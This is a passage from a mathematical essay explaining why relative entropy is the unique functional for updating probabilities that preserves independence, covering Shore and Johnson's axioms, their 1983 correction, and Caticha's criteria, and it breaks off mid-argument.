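# Why relative entropy is the only functional for updating probabilities that preserves independence

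## Changing a probability distribution to fit new information

Relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a number that compares two probability distributions over the same set of possibilities. Statisticians, physicists and engineers use it to revise probabilities. When they learn something that contradicts their current distribution, they consider the distributions that agree with the new information and choose the one with the smallest relative entropy to the old one. Many other formulas could be used instead. Since 1980 several authors have argued that only relative entropy keeps independent things independent when the new information does not connect them. Their critics reply that this requirement, properly interpreted, allows a whole family of formulas.

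A component can have 0, 1 or 2 defects, and an inspector initially gives these three states the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This distribution is the prior, q, and its mean is 0.75 defects. The inspector then learns from a trusted report that the mean is 1.25, so q must be replaced. The new probabilities must sum to 1 and have mean 1.25, which gives two equations for three unknowns. The distributions that fit the report are therefore those of the form (t − 0.25, 1.25 − 2t, t), with t anywhere from 0.25 to 0.625. Each of these is a candidate, p. A method of updating is a rule for choosing one candidate, which becomes the posterior, P.

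### Constraints and marginals

A constraint is information that limits which distributions are allowed. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, defines information this way: "The constraints are the information." Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, requires information to be "testable", meaning that there is a definite procedure for deciding whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. For example, "There is at least a 90 percent probability that θ exceeds 10" is testable, but the news that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might exceed 100 is not. An observation is also a constraint, since it sets the probability of everything that did not happen to zero, and Bayes' rule is then a special case of updating by relative entropy.

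Some constraints concern two systems at once. Suppose p(i, j) is the probability that the first system is in state i and the second in state j. Summing over j gives the first system's marginal, the probabilities for that system alone, and summing over i gives the second's. If p(i, j) equals the product of the two marginals for every i and j, then p is a product distribution and the systems are independent. The marginals alone do not determine the joint distribution. If one machine fails with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.7, the probability that both fail can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and the failures are independent only if it is 0.42.

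### Relative entropy and the exponential form

To choose among candidates one can score them. A functional is a rule that takes a whole function, here a distribution, and returns a single number. Relative entropy is the functional

D(p||q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

with natural logarithms and 0 log 0 counted as 0. For a fair coin as prior and a candidate that gives heads 3/4, it comes to 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or about 0.131. With the two distributions swapped the result is 0.144, so D is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q. Someone who minimises it without having learned anything therefore keeps the prior. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to a state to which q gave none, which means that a state with zero prior probability stays at zero. Caticha accepts this consequence and points out that Bayes' theorem has it too.

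Back to the inspector. The candidate with t = 0.4 scores 0.272, the one with t = 0.6 scores 0.320, and t = 0.5 scores 0.173, which is in fact the minimum. One can find it by looking at shifts that respect the report. Take a probability of 2ε away from "one defect" and give ε each to "none" and "two": the total and the mean stay where they were. At the minimum a tiny shift of this kind must leave D unchanged to first order, or else the shift or its reverse would lower D further. Since D changes with pᵢ at the rate log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1, this requires

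log(P₀/q₀) + log(P₂/q₂) = 2 log(P₁/q₁).

So the three log-ratios are evenly spaced. They lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of defects.

With more states or more constraints nobody wants to list shifts by hand, and Lagrange's method does the same work. Subtract from D each constraint multiplied by an unknown number, set the derivatives to zero as if the probabilities were free, and afterwards choose the unknown numbers so that the constraints hold. These numbers are the Lagrange multipliers. For a fixed mean m of some quantity x, one differentiates

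D(p||q) − λ(Σ xᵢpᵢ − m) − μ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

and gets log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1 = λxᵢ + μ, hence

Pᵢ = qᵢ exp(λxᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ qᵢ exp(λxᵢ).

The posterior is the prior times an exponential, divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the inspector, exp(λ) = 2, so the prior weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are multiplied by 1, 2 and 4 to give 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Dividing by Z = 2 gives P = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The multiplier λ = log 2 ≈ 0.69 is the rate at which the smallest attainable D grows as the required mean rises. Because D is strictly convex in p, at most one distribution minimizes it under a constraint on a mean.

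Jaynes applies the same calculation to an impurity atom that occupies one of many sites in a crystal. X-ray scattering shows that cos(kx) averages 0.3, where x is the position of the site and k is a fixed number. Starting from equal probabilities, he obtains probabilities proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)). The expected value of sin²(kx), which governs how often the atom reflects a neutron, falls from 0.50 to 0.48. The change is small because an average of 0.3 is weak information. An average of 0.95 would have lowered the expected value to 0.09.

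### When two functionals count as the same

Suppose the inspector scores candidates by 3D + 7 instead of D. The three scores above become 7.82, 7.96 and 7.52, and t = 0.5 is still selected, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant do not change the order of the scores. Two functionals are equivalent if they select the same posterior for every prior and every set of constraints. A proof based only on which posterior is selected cannot distinguish between equivalent functionals.

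This is why the uniqueness theorems come with a qualification. Caticha's derivation, for instance, ends with the general form

Σ (a pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + b pᵢ + c)

and then discards a, b and c. The c terms do not involve p. The b terms add up to b for every candidate, because every candidate sums to 1. The factor a changes only the scale, or, if negative, turns a minimum into a maximum. That is all that "unique up to additive and multiplicative terms" means. The freedom is really a bit wider, since any strictly increasing function of D, such as its exponential, also ranks the candidates in the same order.

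### The rivals

The best-known competitors form a family with an index α, the order, built on the sum

Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α).

One minimises this sum when α is above 1 or below 0, and maximises it when α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 and α = 0 the sum is the same for every candidate without zeros, so it can't rank them. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α(α − 1) fixes this and makes every case a minimisation. The resulting expression tends to D(p||q) as α approaches 1, and to the reversed divergence, D(q||p), as α approaches 0. The Rényi and Tsallis entropies, two generalisations of entropy that physicists use, are different functions of the same sum for a given positive order other than 1, and both give the same posterior.

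Applied to the inspector's problem, four members of the family give four answers:

| Order α | Functional | Posterior for 0, 1 and 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | reversed divergence, Σ q log(q/p), minimised | 0.268, 0.213, 0.518 |
| 1/2 | sum of square roots, Σ √(pq), maximised | 0.260, 0.230, 0.510 |
| 1 | relative entropy, Σ p log(p/q), minimised | 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 |
| 2 | sum of squares, Σ p²/q, minimised | 0.227, 0.295, 0.477 |

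With equal prior probabilities, the functionals at orders 2 and 1/2 reduce to the sum of p² and the sum of √p, apart from a constant factor. None of the four posteriors looks absurd, and each has mean 1.25 before rounding. The differences can be larger with another mean. If the report had put the mean at 1.7, the sum of squares would select (0, 0.3, 0.7), giving a faultless component zero probability, though the report never said that one was impossible. Relative entropy would give that state a probability of about 7 percent.

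A broader class takes in the whole family. A ratio-form functional, which statisticians call an f-divergence, has the form

Σ qᵢ φ(pᵢ/qᵢ)

for some convex function φ of one variable. Relative entropy is the case φ(u) = u log u, and φ(u) = u² gives the sum of squares. What these functionals share is indifference to how finely one describes the states. Split a state into two halves, each with half the prior and half the candidate probability, and the total does not move. The ordinary squared distance Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² fails this test and has no ratio form. Caticha (2003), in *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, reaches the ratio form halfway through an earlier derivation, by requiring that the choice of coordinates for labelling the states make no difference to the ranking.

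The class also has members outside the order-α family. For example, φ(u) = |u − 1| gives the sum of absolute differences, Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. In the inspector's problem, this functional selects (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), as relative entropy does. But if the mean is 1 instead of 1.25, relative entropy selects (0.369, 0.261, 0.369) and the sum of absolute differences selects (0.375, 0.25, 0.375), so the two are not equivalent.

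### Why this function and not another?

The logarithmic formula was in use long before anyone tried to show that it was the only suitable one. Jaynes recounts that Gibbs derived the main distributions of his 1902 statistical mechanics by minimising the average of a logarithm under constraints such as a fixed mean energy. Gibbs gave no clear reason for choosing that function, and Jaynes says the method seemed arbitrary to many people for sixty years.

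A reason of sorts came from communication theory. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a measure H of how uncertain one is about an outcome, and asked three things of it. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. For equally likely outcomes it should grow with their number. And if one breaks a choice into two successive choices, H should be the weighted sum of the parts, so that

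H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

Only H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with K positive, meets all three demands, and the choice of K sets the unit. In 1956 Faddeev got the same result from fewer assumptions. According to *Functional Equations II* (2017), continuity and the rule for successive choices are enough to fix entropy up to a scalar multiple. Shannon called his theorem "in no way necessary" to his theory and thought the real justification for his definitions lay in their consequences.

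In 1957 Jaynes turned the measure into a method of inference called maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the largest H among those that fit the information. For n states with equal prior probabilities, D(p||q) = log n − H(p), so maximising entropy is the same as minimising relative entropy from a uniform prior. The version for an arbitrary prior came from statistics. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* recounts that Kullback and Leibler had introduced D as a measure of divergence between populations, for use in telling them apart. Kullback later made minimising D a general principle.

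Shannon's theorem does not justify updating probabilities by maximising entropy. It shows that H is the only measure of uncertainty with three particular properties, but not why the best revision should maximise that measure. In a 2003 paper, Caticha asks what would be wrong with using the standard deviation instead. Shannon's H also contains no prior, and Shannon was not concerned with changing one distribution into another.

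In 1968 Jaynes responded to the claim that maximising −Σ p log p has no more significance than maximising any other convex function with a counting argument. If an experiment is repeated M times, many different sequences of results can produce the same set of frequencies f. For large M, the logarithm of the number of these sequences, divided by M, approaches −Σ fᵢ log fᵢ, so the distribution of maximum entropy is also the set of frequencies that can come about in the most ways. Jaynes thought it impossible for any alternative to match this and the method's other good properties, and he thought someone could probably now prove this, but he did not supply a proof.

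The counting argument is sound where it applies, but it depends on a particular way of counting. Niven (2005), in *Combinatorial Information Theory*, regards the argument as more fundamental than any set of axioms, and reasonably concludes that systems with other counting rules need other entropies. The argument is therefore a poor foundation for the claim that one functional should serve for every problem. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, took a different approach and derived both maximum entropy and minimum divergence from a game.

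In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson put their conditions on the updating procedure itself rather than on a measure of uncertainty. They call D(p||q) "cross-entropy", but in machine learning that word usually means −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which equals D(p||q) + H(p). Minimising that quantity over p is a different problem from minimising D(p||q). In the inspector's case, it would select (0.375, 0, 0.625), which gives a single defect zero probability. Caticha maximises −D, which he calls "entropy".

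## Shore and Johnson: consistency singles out relative entropy

Shore and Johnson set out their argument in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a 1978 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory, and published it in a journal in January 1980. By then people were maximising entropy in work on traffic networks, queues, radio astronomy and the stock market, but the method was still controversial. One user, Benes, called it "a reasonable and systematic way of throwing up our hands". Its defenders mostly relied on Shannon's theorem. They argued that if entropy is the right measure of uncertainty, one should choose the distribution with the most entropy that fits the information, and so assume nothing more.

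Shore and Johnson thought this made the method plausible without answering a sceptic who asks "why maximize entropy; why not some other function?" Their own conditions apply to the method of updating, and all come from the idea that two ways of solving a problem should give the same answer. They compare this with Richard Cox's derivation of the rules of probability from a similar demand for consistency.

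Let q∘I be the posterior that a method selects given the prior q and the information I. Shore and Johnson assume that the system has an unknown true distribution, which I restricts to a set of candidates. This set must be closed and convex, meaning it contains its boundary and every mixture of two of its members. Constraints that fix or bound means produce such sets. The prior must give every state a positive probability. They also assume that the method minimises some functional of a candidate p and the prior q, and initially require only that this functional be "well-behaved". They prove that minimising any functional that meets their axioms gives the same posterior as minimising relative entropy in every problem.

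### The four axioms

The first axiom, uniqueness, requires that a given prior and given information lead to one posterior. This rules out the sum of absolute differences, Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. Suppose that under the prior two machines fail independently, each with probability 1/2, so the four joint states have probability 1/4 each. We then learn that the failure probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. Every candidate posterior that gives a double failure a probability between 0.35 and 0.45 has the minimum sum, 0.4, so minimizing the sum does not determine a single posterior.

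The second axiom, invariance, requires that the result of an update not depend on the coordinates used to describe the states. Suppose one engineer describes a wire by its diameter and another by its cross-sectional area. If the first updates her distribution and then converts it to areas, she should get the same distribution as the second, who works with areas throughout. When the list of states is finite, the only possible change of description is to relabel them, so the axiom reduces to permutation symmetry.

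The third axiom is system independence. Let q₁ and q₂ be the priors of two systems, I₁ information about the first and I₂ information about the second. One can update each system by itself, or form the joint prior q₁q₂ and update that with both pieces of information at once. The axiom is

(q₁q₂)∘(I₁ and I₂) = (q₁∘I₁)(q₂∘I₂).

For the two machines, this rules out every joint posterior except the one in which both fail with probability 0.42.

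Subset independence, the fourth axiom, concerns a system whose states fall into disjoint subsets S₁, S₂, and so on. The information may include a separate item Iₖ about the probabilities conditional on each subset, together with an item M that fixes the total probability of each subset. The axiom requires that updating the whole distribution and then conditioning on Sₖ give the same result as conditioning the prior on Sₖ and then updating with Iₖ alone. Suppose the inspector, whose prior for 0, 1 and 2 defects was (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), learns only that two defects have probability 0.4. The remaining 0.6 must be split between the other two states in the old proportion of two to one, which gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Minimising squared distance would lower both of their probabilities by 0.075 and give (0.425, 0.175, 0.4), so that functional fails the axiom.

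This last axiom has drawn an objection unrelated to independent systems. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (Hunter 2013), a 1980s workshop paper that went online much later, considers cases like the inspector's, where the new information concerns only the totals of the subsets. In these cases, the axiom implies that new probabilities for the subsets never change probabilities conditional on a subset. Hunter takes a counterexample from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose you learn that the physical probability of heads on a coin's next flip is 2/3. This is evidence that the coin did not come from the US mint, even supposing that the flip lands heads. So the probability that the coin came from the mint, conditional on heads, goes down.

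The example is less damaging than it looks, because you have learned a fact about the coin as well as a new probability for heads. If the states specify the coin's bias, that fact rules out some of them, and conditioning on it gives Skyrms's answer without violating the axiom. Hunter believes there is some plausible reply but omits it for lack of space. He is right more generally that the theorem can only be as convincing as its axioms, and that anyone who accepts subset independence because relative entropy satisfies it is arguing in a circle.

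### From the axioms to the logarithm

The proof narrows the functional in stages. It begins with subset independence. Hold the total probabilities of two subsets fixed. The best arrangement inside the first subset can't depend on the arrangement inside the second. Now move a little probability around among three states of the first subset, as in the shift that solved the inspector's original problem. Whether the move is an improvement can depend only on the probabilities of those three states. By comparing the derivatives of the functional for moves of this kind, Shore and Johnson show that it must be equivalent to a sum of separate contributions, one per state:

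Σ f(pᵢ, qᵢ).

Permutation symmetry makes f the same function for every state.

Invariance comes next, and it needs a continuum of states. The sum is then an integral of f(p(x), q(x)), where p and q are densities, that is, probabilities per unit of x. If one measures the wire in centimetres instead of millimetres, both densities become ten times larger and the range of integration becomes ten times shorter. A general change of coordinates multiplies the densities by a factor J that varies from place to place. The selected posterior has to stay the same through all such changes, and this requires

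f(Jp, Jq) = J f(p, q),

apart from terms that never affect the choice. Setting J = 1/q gives f(p, q) = q f(p/q, 1). Write φ(s) for f(s, 1), and the functional has the ratio form

∫ q φ(p/q) dx.

Subset independence implies more here than Shore and Johnson derive from it. Let u be the derivative of φ, as a function of the ratio s = p/q. If the total probability of a subset changes by a factor k, so does the ratio for every state in it, but the conditional posterior must not change. The optimum inside a subset depends on comparisons between values of u, as in the inspector's condition that one state's value lie midway between two others. For these comparisons to give the same result at every k, u must satisfy u(ks) = a u(s) + b, where a and b don't depend on s. Only powers of s and the logarithm have this property, so the only ratio-form functionals left are the order-α family, and the remaining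 axiom must determine α.

To apply it, let the information fix the mean of a quantity a₁(x₁) in the first system and of a₂(x₂) in the second. Let r₁ and r₂ be the ratios of posterior to prior when one updates the systems separately. By Lagrange's method,

u(r₁) = λ₁a₁ + μ₁ and u(r₂) = λ₂a₂ + μ₂.

The joint problem has the same two constraints on means and a single normalisation. It has its own multipliers, which need not equal the earlier ones, so mark them with a prime. System independence makes the joint ratio r₁r₂. Hence

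u(r₁r₂) = λ₁′a₁ + λ₂′a₂ + μ′.

Subtracting the two separate conditions from this one gives

u(r₁r₂) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + (λ₁′ − λ₁)a₁ + (λ₂′ − λ₂)a₂ + constant.

Each term on the right depends on x₁ alone or on x₂ alone. Differentiate with respect to x₁ and then with respect to x₂, and everything on the right disappears. On the left, with s = r₁r₂, what remains is u′(s) + s u″(s), multiplied by the rates at which r₁ and r₂ vary. Where both ratios do vary, it follows that

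u′(s) + s u″(s) = 0.

The left side is the derivative of s u′(s), so s u′(s) is a constant, a, and u(s) = a log s + b. Integrating again gives φ(s) = a s log s + (b − a)s + c. Substituting this into the ratio form gives a·D(p||q) plus a constant, with a > 0, which is equivalent to relative entropy. For the other members of the order-α family, u(s) is a multiple of s^(α−1), and u′(s) + s u″(s) is the same multiple of (α − 1)² s^(α−2), which is nonzero because α ≠ 1.

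With the logarithm, the extra terms from the multipliers are zero, and each system keeps the multiplier it had alone. In the original problem, where the reported mean number of defects was 1.25, the inspector's multiplier was log 2, and it stays log 2 however many unrelated components one adds to the calculation.

The proof uses derivatives in several places. Shore and Johnson differentiate the functional to get the sum, and Lagrange's method needs φ to have a derivative. The final equation contains u″, so φ must have three. This last demand is heavier than the conclusion requires. Let the information fix both marginals completely. Choose two states i and i′ of the first system and two states j and j′ of the second, add a tiny amount to the probabilities of (i, j) and (i′, j′), and take the same amount from (i, j′) and (i′, j). Neither marginal moves, so at the optimum the score must not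 change to first order. If the ratios for i′ and j′ are both 1, this condition is

u(rᵢrⱼ) = u(rᵢ) + u(rⱼ) − u(1).

We can give rᵢ and rⱼ any positive values by choosing the priors and marginals. The only continuous solutions are again a log s + b. A continuous first derivative of φ is therefore enough for this step, and the argument works for finite lists of states as well as for a continuum.

### The correction of 1983

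The 1978 report and the 1980 paper presented the result for both continuous densities and discrete distributions. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, withdrew the discrete case because the four axioms do not imply that one should minimise relative entropy when they are restricted to discrete distributions.

The gap is in the invariance step. For a finite list of states, the only coordinate changes are relabellings, and symmetry under relabelling does not force p and q to enter through their ratio. For example, a method that ignores the prior and always maximises −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ selects one posterior, treats all labels alike, and gives a product distribution when the information concerns two systems separately. It also satisfies subset independence, since it ignores the prior within each subset too. Yet an inspector who used it and learned nothing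 would replace the prior (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Minimising Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ²) satisfies the same conditions, and with no information it would move the inspector from the same prior to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Johnson and Shore corrected the theorem by adding the axiom that the posterior equals the prior if the new information is consistent with the prior. Both of these methods violate this axiom. Among functionals of the form Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ^β), only β = 1 leaves every prior unchanged when the prior already satisfies the new information.

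In the continuous case, this axiom follows from the others. An integral of q φ(p/q) with φ strictly convex has its minimum at p = q, so a prior that already fits the information is left unchanged. The method that ignores the prior fails invariance in this case, because the integral of p log p changes under a change of coordinates. Later lists often include the axiom as a fifth. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, call a version of it "maximality", meaning that without information the answer is the uniform distribution, and say Shore and Johnson assumed it only implicitly. That is true of the 1980 paper, but the 1983 note states the general axiom explicitly.

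### Relative entropy passes the test

The argument so far rules out alternatives to relative entropy. The axioms could still contradict one another, leaving no functional that satisfies them all, so Shore and Johnson also prove that relative entropy satisfies them.

Most of it is short. Strict convexity gives uniqueness for any convex set of candidates. The ratio p/q does not change with the coordinates, which takes care of invariance. For subset independence, let mₖ and Qₖ be the total probabilities that p and q give to Sₖ. The logarithm lets one split the score:

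D(p||q) = Σ mₖ log(mₖ/Qₖ) + Σ mₖ Dₖ,

where Dₖ is the relative entropy of p conditional on Sₖ from q conditional on Sₖ. The item M fixes the first sum. In the second, each Dₖ involves one subset only, so one minimises it using the information about that subset and nothing else.

System independence rests on a similar split. Let p be any joint candidate, correlated or not, with marginals p₁ and p₂. Then p/(q₁q₂) is the product of p/(p₁p₂) and (p₁p₂)/(q₁q₂), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

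D(p||q₁q₂) = Σ p log(p/(p₁p₂)) + Σ p log((p₁p₂)/(q₁q₂)).

The last logarithm is log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂). The first of these terms depends only on the state of the first system and the second only on the state of the second, so their averages under p depend only on the marginals. One gets the same averages under p₁p₂. The second sum is therefore D(p₁p₂||q₁q₂), and

D(p||q₁q₂) − D(p₁p₂||q₁q₂) = D(p||p₁p₂).

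The right side is the mutual information of the two systems. *Relative Entropy, Probabilistic Inference and AI* (Shore 2013), another workshop paper from the 1980s, explains it as an expected gain. Learning the state of one system can change the distribution for the other, and the mutual information is the size of that change, measured by relative entropy and averaged over the possible states. Like every relative entropy, it is never negative, and it is zero only if p = p₁p₂.

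Information about each system separately restricts only the marginals, so if a correlated distribution p satisfies it, the product of its marginals, p₁p₂, does too. The product's score is lower by exactly the mutual information of p, so no correlated distribution can be the minimum. The score of a product distribution is D(p₁||q₁) + D(p₂||q₂), and minimising each term separately gives the product of the separate posteriors.

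We can check this with the two machines. With the marginals fixed at 0.6 and 0.7, the independent candidate has a relative entropy of 0.102. A candidate that raises the probability of a double failure from 0.42 to 0.5 has a relative entropy of 0.166. The difference, 0.063 when computed from the unrounded values, is the second candidate's mutual information.

### Why additivity is a weaker demand

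It is tempting to summarise all this by saying that relative entropy is additive for independent systems. It is additive. For product distributions,

D(p₁p₂||q₁q₂) = D(p₁||q₁) + D(p₂||q₂),

and Shore lists this among the properties that make relative entropy a good measure of information. But additivity is a statement about the scores of product distributions. It contains nothing about correlated ones, and a correlated candidate may score better than every product.

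The reversed divergence, Σ q log(q/p), shows that this can happen. It also contains the logarithm of a ratio, so it adds up over independent systems in the same way. For a uniform prior, minimising it amounts to maximising Σ log pᵢ, the Burg entropy, which has important uses in estimating spectra, as *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) notes. The reversed divergence also satisfies invariance and subset independence, because it is the member of the order-α family with α = 0. But minimising it makes the two machines' failures correlated, although the prior has no correlation and the report mentions none. The probability that both fail becomes 0.434 instead of 0.42, and this joint distribution scores 0.1049, lower than the independent one's 0.1076.

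The identity for relative entropy shows what goes wrong. For the reversed divergence, the difference between the score of a candidate p and the score of the product of its marginals is

Σ q₁q₂ log((p₁p₂)/p).

The average is now over the prior instead of the candidate, and it can be negative. In the example it is −0.0027. Preserving independence requires both using the logarithm and averaging it with the candidate's probabilities.

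Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, point out that the Rényi entropies have the same problem as the reversed divergence: they are additive for independent variables, but maximising them can still give a correlated joint distribution. In 1979 Johnson had published a characterisation that started from the properties of a measure and arrived at both directed divergences, D(p||q) and D(q||p), and their linear combinations. The two divergences have much in common as measures of the difference between distributions. System independence separates them only when one uses them to choose a posterior from candidates that include correlated distributions.

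### Two wordings of one axiom

One of Shore and Johnson's formal axioms starts from a product prior and information about each of two systems, and requires the joint posterior to be a product. It does not assume that the systems are already known to be independent. Their informal summary, read by itself, suggests that assumption because it says that it should not matter whether one accounts for "independent information about independent systems" separately or together.

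In their 1980 paper, Shore and Johnson introduce the system independence axiom by explaining that one expects the joint posterior to be the product of the separate posteriors "whether or not" the true joint distribution is a product. Their reason is that the priors are independent and the new information contains nothing about an interaction. They treat a posterior as an estimate of the true distribution based on the information given, so it can be a product even if the systems turn out to be correlated.

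The informal sentence can also be read in other ways. On one reading, we know that the systems are independent, so we search only among product distributions. Every additive functional then meets the requirement, including the reversed divergence. On another, we compare only the marginals and require the joint posterior to give each system the same probabilities as separate updating does. For the two machines, every joint distribution that fits the report meets this requirement, because the report fixes both marginals.

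Later papers have often mistaken the informal sentence for the axiom. Korbel writes that the original formulation requires consistent marginals and permits a broad class of functionals, and he attributes the product requirement to a later paper by Shore and Johnson, but the formula in their 1980 paper already includes it. Somazzi and Garlaschelli write that Shore and Johnson "inadvertently" made a "hidden assumption" when they let the joint distribution factorise. But the factorisation is part of the axiom, and Somazzi and Garlaschelli include it when they reproduce the axiom a few lines earlier. Ferro and colleagues distinguish a weak axiom, which they call system independence, from a strong one, which requires the joint posterior to be a product. They correctly report that the proof uses the strong one, which is also the axiom that Shore and Johnson wrote down. Jizba and Korbel, in *When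 Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), likewise use the name strong system independence for the version that leads back to Shannon's entropy.

None of this shows that the axiom is right. Somazzi and Garlaschelli also raise the substantive objection that having separate information about two systems does not guarantee that the systems are independent. Shore and Johnson would agree, and still choose a product posterior. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, judges that the uniqueness proofs in this field are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The discrete version of 1980 was flawed until Shore and Johnson corrected it. Only the criticism about strong assumptions has force against the continuous version, because the logarithm follows once one grants that the posterior must be a product.

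## Caticha: independence is kept unless the information speaks against it

Shore and Johnson's proof depends on one requirement, that the joint posterior must be a product if the prior makes two systems independent and the new information concerns each of them separately. They defended this as a matter of consistency. Caticha, a physicist at the University at Albany, imposes the same requirement because he is designing a tool for revising beliefs and wants it to preserve independence until there is evidence of a connection.

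### Leaving out the rest of the world

Caticha starts from how scientists work. Every model includes a few variables and leaves out everything else. An engineer who wants to know how often a pump will fail does not include the traffic outside the plant. She assumes that what she has left out is independent enough of the pump not to matter. Without this assumption, she would have to understand the whole universe before she could study any part of it. Caticha therefore asks that a method of updating allow such omissions. When two systems are independent under the prior and we get new information about only one of them, including the other in the analysis should make no difference.

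Mathematically, this becomes Shore and Johnson's formula for system independence, which says that if separate updating turns q₁ into P₁ and q₂ into P₂, joint updating must turn q₁q₂ into P₁P₂. But Caticha writes that his criterion "is not a consistency requirement". In a consistency argument, the prior and the new information both show that the systems are independent, so joint and separate treatment must agree. In Caticha's case, the new information leaves open whether they are independent. The systems may be correlated, which would make the product wrong, but he keeps it because the prior was a product and the new information gives no reason to change that. Caticha and Adom Giffin published another argument in 2006 for systems already known to be independent. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference and the Foundations of Physics*, presents it as evidence that the design is robust.

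The theorem can establish less if its criteria are design choices. Caticha says that nature does not impose them, so someone can reject them and want a different tool without contradicting herself. His case against the other functionals is that they "demonstrably fail to perform as desired", which is only as strong as the reasons for desiring that performance. He mostly argues from the success of methods that keep independence. In 2003 he noted that physicists use them to describe gases, liquids, solids and plasmas correctly. He conceded in the same paper that maximising rival entropies also seems to give reasonable results in a variety of physical examples. By 2021 he was arguing that one can also derive the successful distributions among these results from relative entropy.

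### Skilling's ranking

Shore and Johnson assumed that updating means minimising some functional. Caticha justifies this with an idea from John Skilling, who in 1988 published axioms for choosing among positive functions of any kind, such as the brightness of the points in an image. Skilling ranks the candidates by preference and takes the top one. Whatever the criterion, the ranking should be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Such a ranking can be expressed by giving each candidate a number, with higher numbers for better candidates. The number is a functional of the candidate, and since the aim is to update from a prior, it must also depend on the prior. Caticha calls it the entropy and writes it S.

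Transitivity alone does not guarantee that real numbers can represent a ranking. Suppose we rank distributions over three states by the probability of the first state, and use the probability of the second only to break ties. This ranking is transitive and compares every pair, but no assignment of real numbers reproduces it. Each value of the first probability would need its own interval of numbers, and the real line cannot hold uncountably many non-overlapping intervals. Skilling's argument therefore also needs the mild assumption that the ranking is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in either of two distributions never reverses a strict preference between them.

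The ranking may also end in a tie. Suppose a coin's prior is even and we learn that one side has a probability of at least 0.8, but not which side. Then 0.8 for heads and 0.8 for tails are equally good by symmetry. Shore and Johnson exclude this problem because its candidates do not form a convex set. Caticha sees no reason to exclude it and accepts two equally preferable answers.

He also wants one ranking for all problems. If different subjects called for different methods, we would have to know a good deal about a problem before choosing a method, and we need a method most when we know little. Also, if one engineer uses the sum of squares for her machine and another uses the sum of square roots for his, neither has a rule for the two machines together.

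Requiring a single ranking makes a proof possible because of a principle Caticha quotes from Skilling: "If a general theory exists, then it must apply to special cases". We look for special cases where the right answer is clear and discard every functional that gets any of them wrong. If only one functional remains, we use it for every problem, including those where nobody knows the right answer. Caticha calls this induction and accepts the risk that the special cases are badly chosen, or that they conflict and rule out every functional.

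### Minimal updating

In each of Caticha's special cases, something should stay as it was. The cases come from what he calls the principle of minimal updating, under which beliefs should change only as far as the new information requires. He compares the principle to inertia in mechanics. To apply it, he picks out a feature of the prior that the new information does not concern and requires that feature to stay the same. He does not use the principle to justify minimising some distance between the posterior and the prior. That would be circular as an argument for relative entropy, since the choice of distance is what is in dispute. He prefers to require that something stay the same because there is only one way to do that, whereas there are many ways to change it.

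In the simplest case, there is no new information and the posterior must equal the prior. Johnson and Shore had to add this as an axiom in 1983 for their theorem to hold for finite sets of states. Caticha considers it part of rational belief, since he finds it hard to imagine a notion of rationality that lets people change their minds for no reason.

### The first criterion: subsets of states

Caticha's first criterion is a form of subset independence. Information about one set of states must not change probabilities conditional on a second, non-overlapping set. It may change the total probability of the second set, because all probabilities must sum to 1.

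To see what this does to the functional, divide the states into a set D and the rest, and fix the total probability of each part. The news is that some quantity a has a given average over the rest, so that Σ aⱼpⱼ = A, where j runs over the states outside D. By Lagrange's method the best candidate satisfies

∂S/∂pᵢ = λ for states i in D,

∂S/∂pⱼ = λ′ + μaⱼ for states j outside D.

Now let the numbers aⱼ change. The probabilities outside D move, and those inside must not. Caticha concludes that ∂S/∂pᵢ cannot depend on any pⱼ outside D. This has to hold however one draws the boundary, so ∂S/∂pᵢ can depend on no candidate probability except pᵢ. A change in the prior outside D must not matter inside D either, which leaves qᵢ as the only prior probability in the expression. Finally, the labels of the states mean nothing, so two states with the same numbers must get the same treatment. Hence ∂S/∂pᵢ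 = f(pᵢ, qᵢ), with one function f for all states. Integrating gives

S = Σ F(pᵢ, qᵢ).

"Cannot depend" does not follow from "must not move". Maximising exp(−D(p||q)) selects the same posteriors as relative entropy, so this score meets the criterion. Yet its derivative with respect to pᵢ depends on all the other probabilities through the factor exp(−D), which the multipliers absorb. The criterion therefore shows only that S is equivalent to a sum of this kind, which is how Shore and Johnson put it. Their proof, which compares small shifts among three states, is also safer. Caticha divides the states down to single ones, where the criterion has no content because the probability of a state conditional on itself is always 1. The conclusion is still sound, and the rest of the argument can start from the sum.

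### The second criterion: news about one system

Suppose the news fixes the first system's distribution completely, at P₁, and there is no news about the second. The joint candidates are all the distributions p(i, j) with

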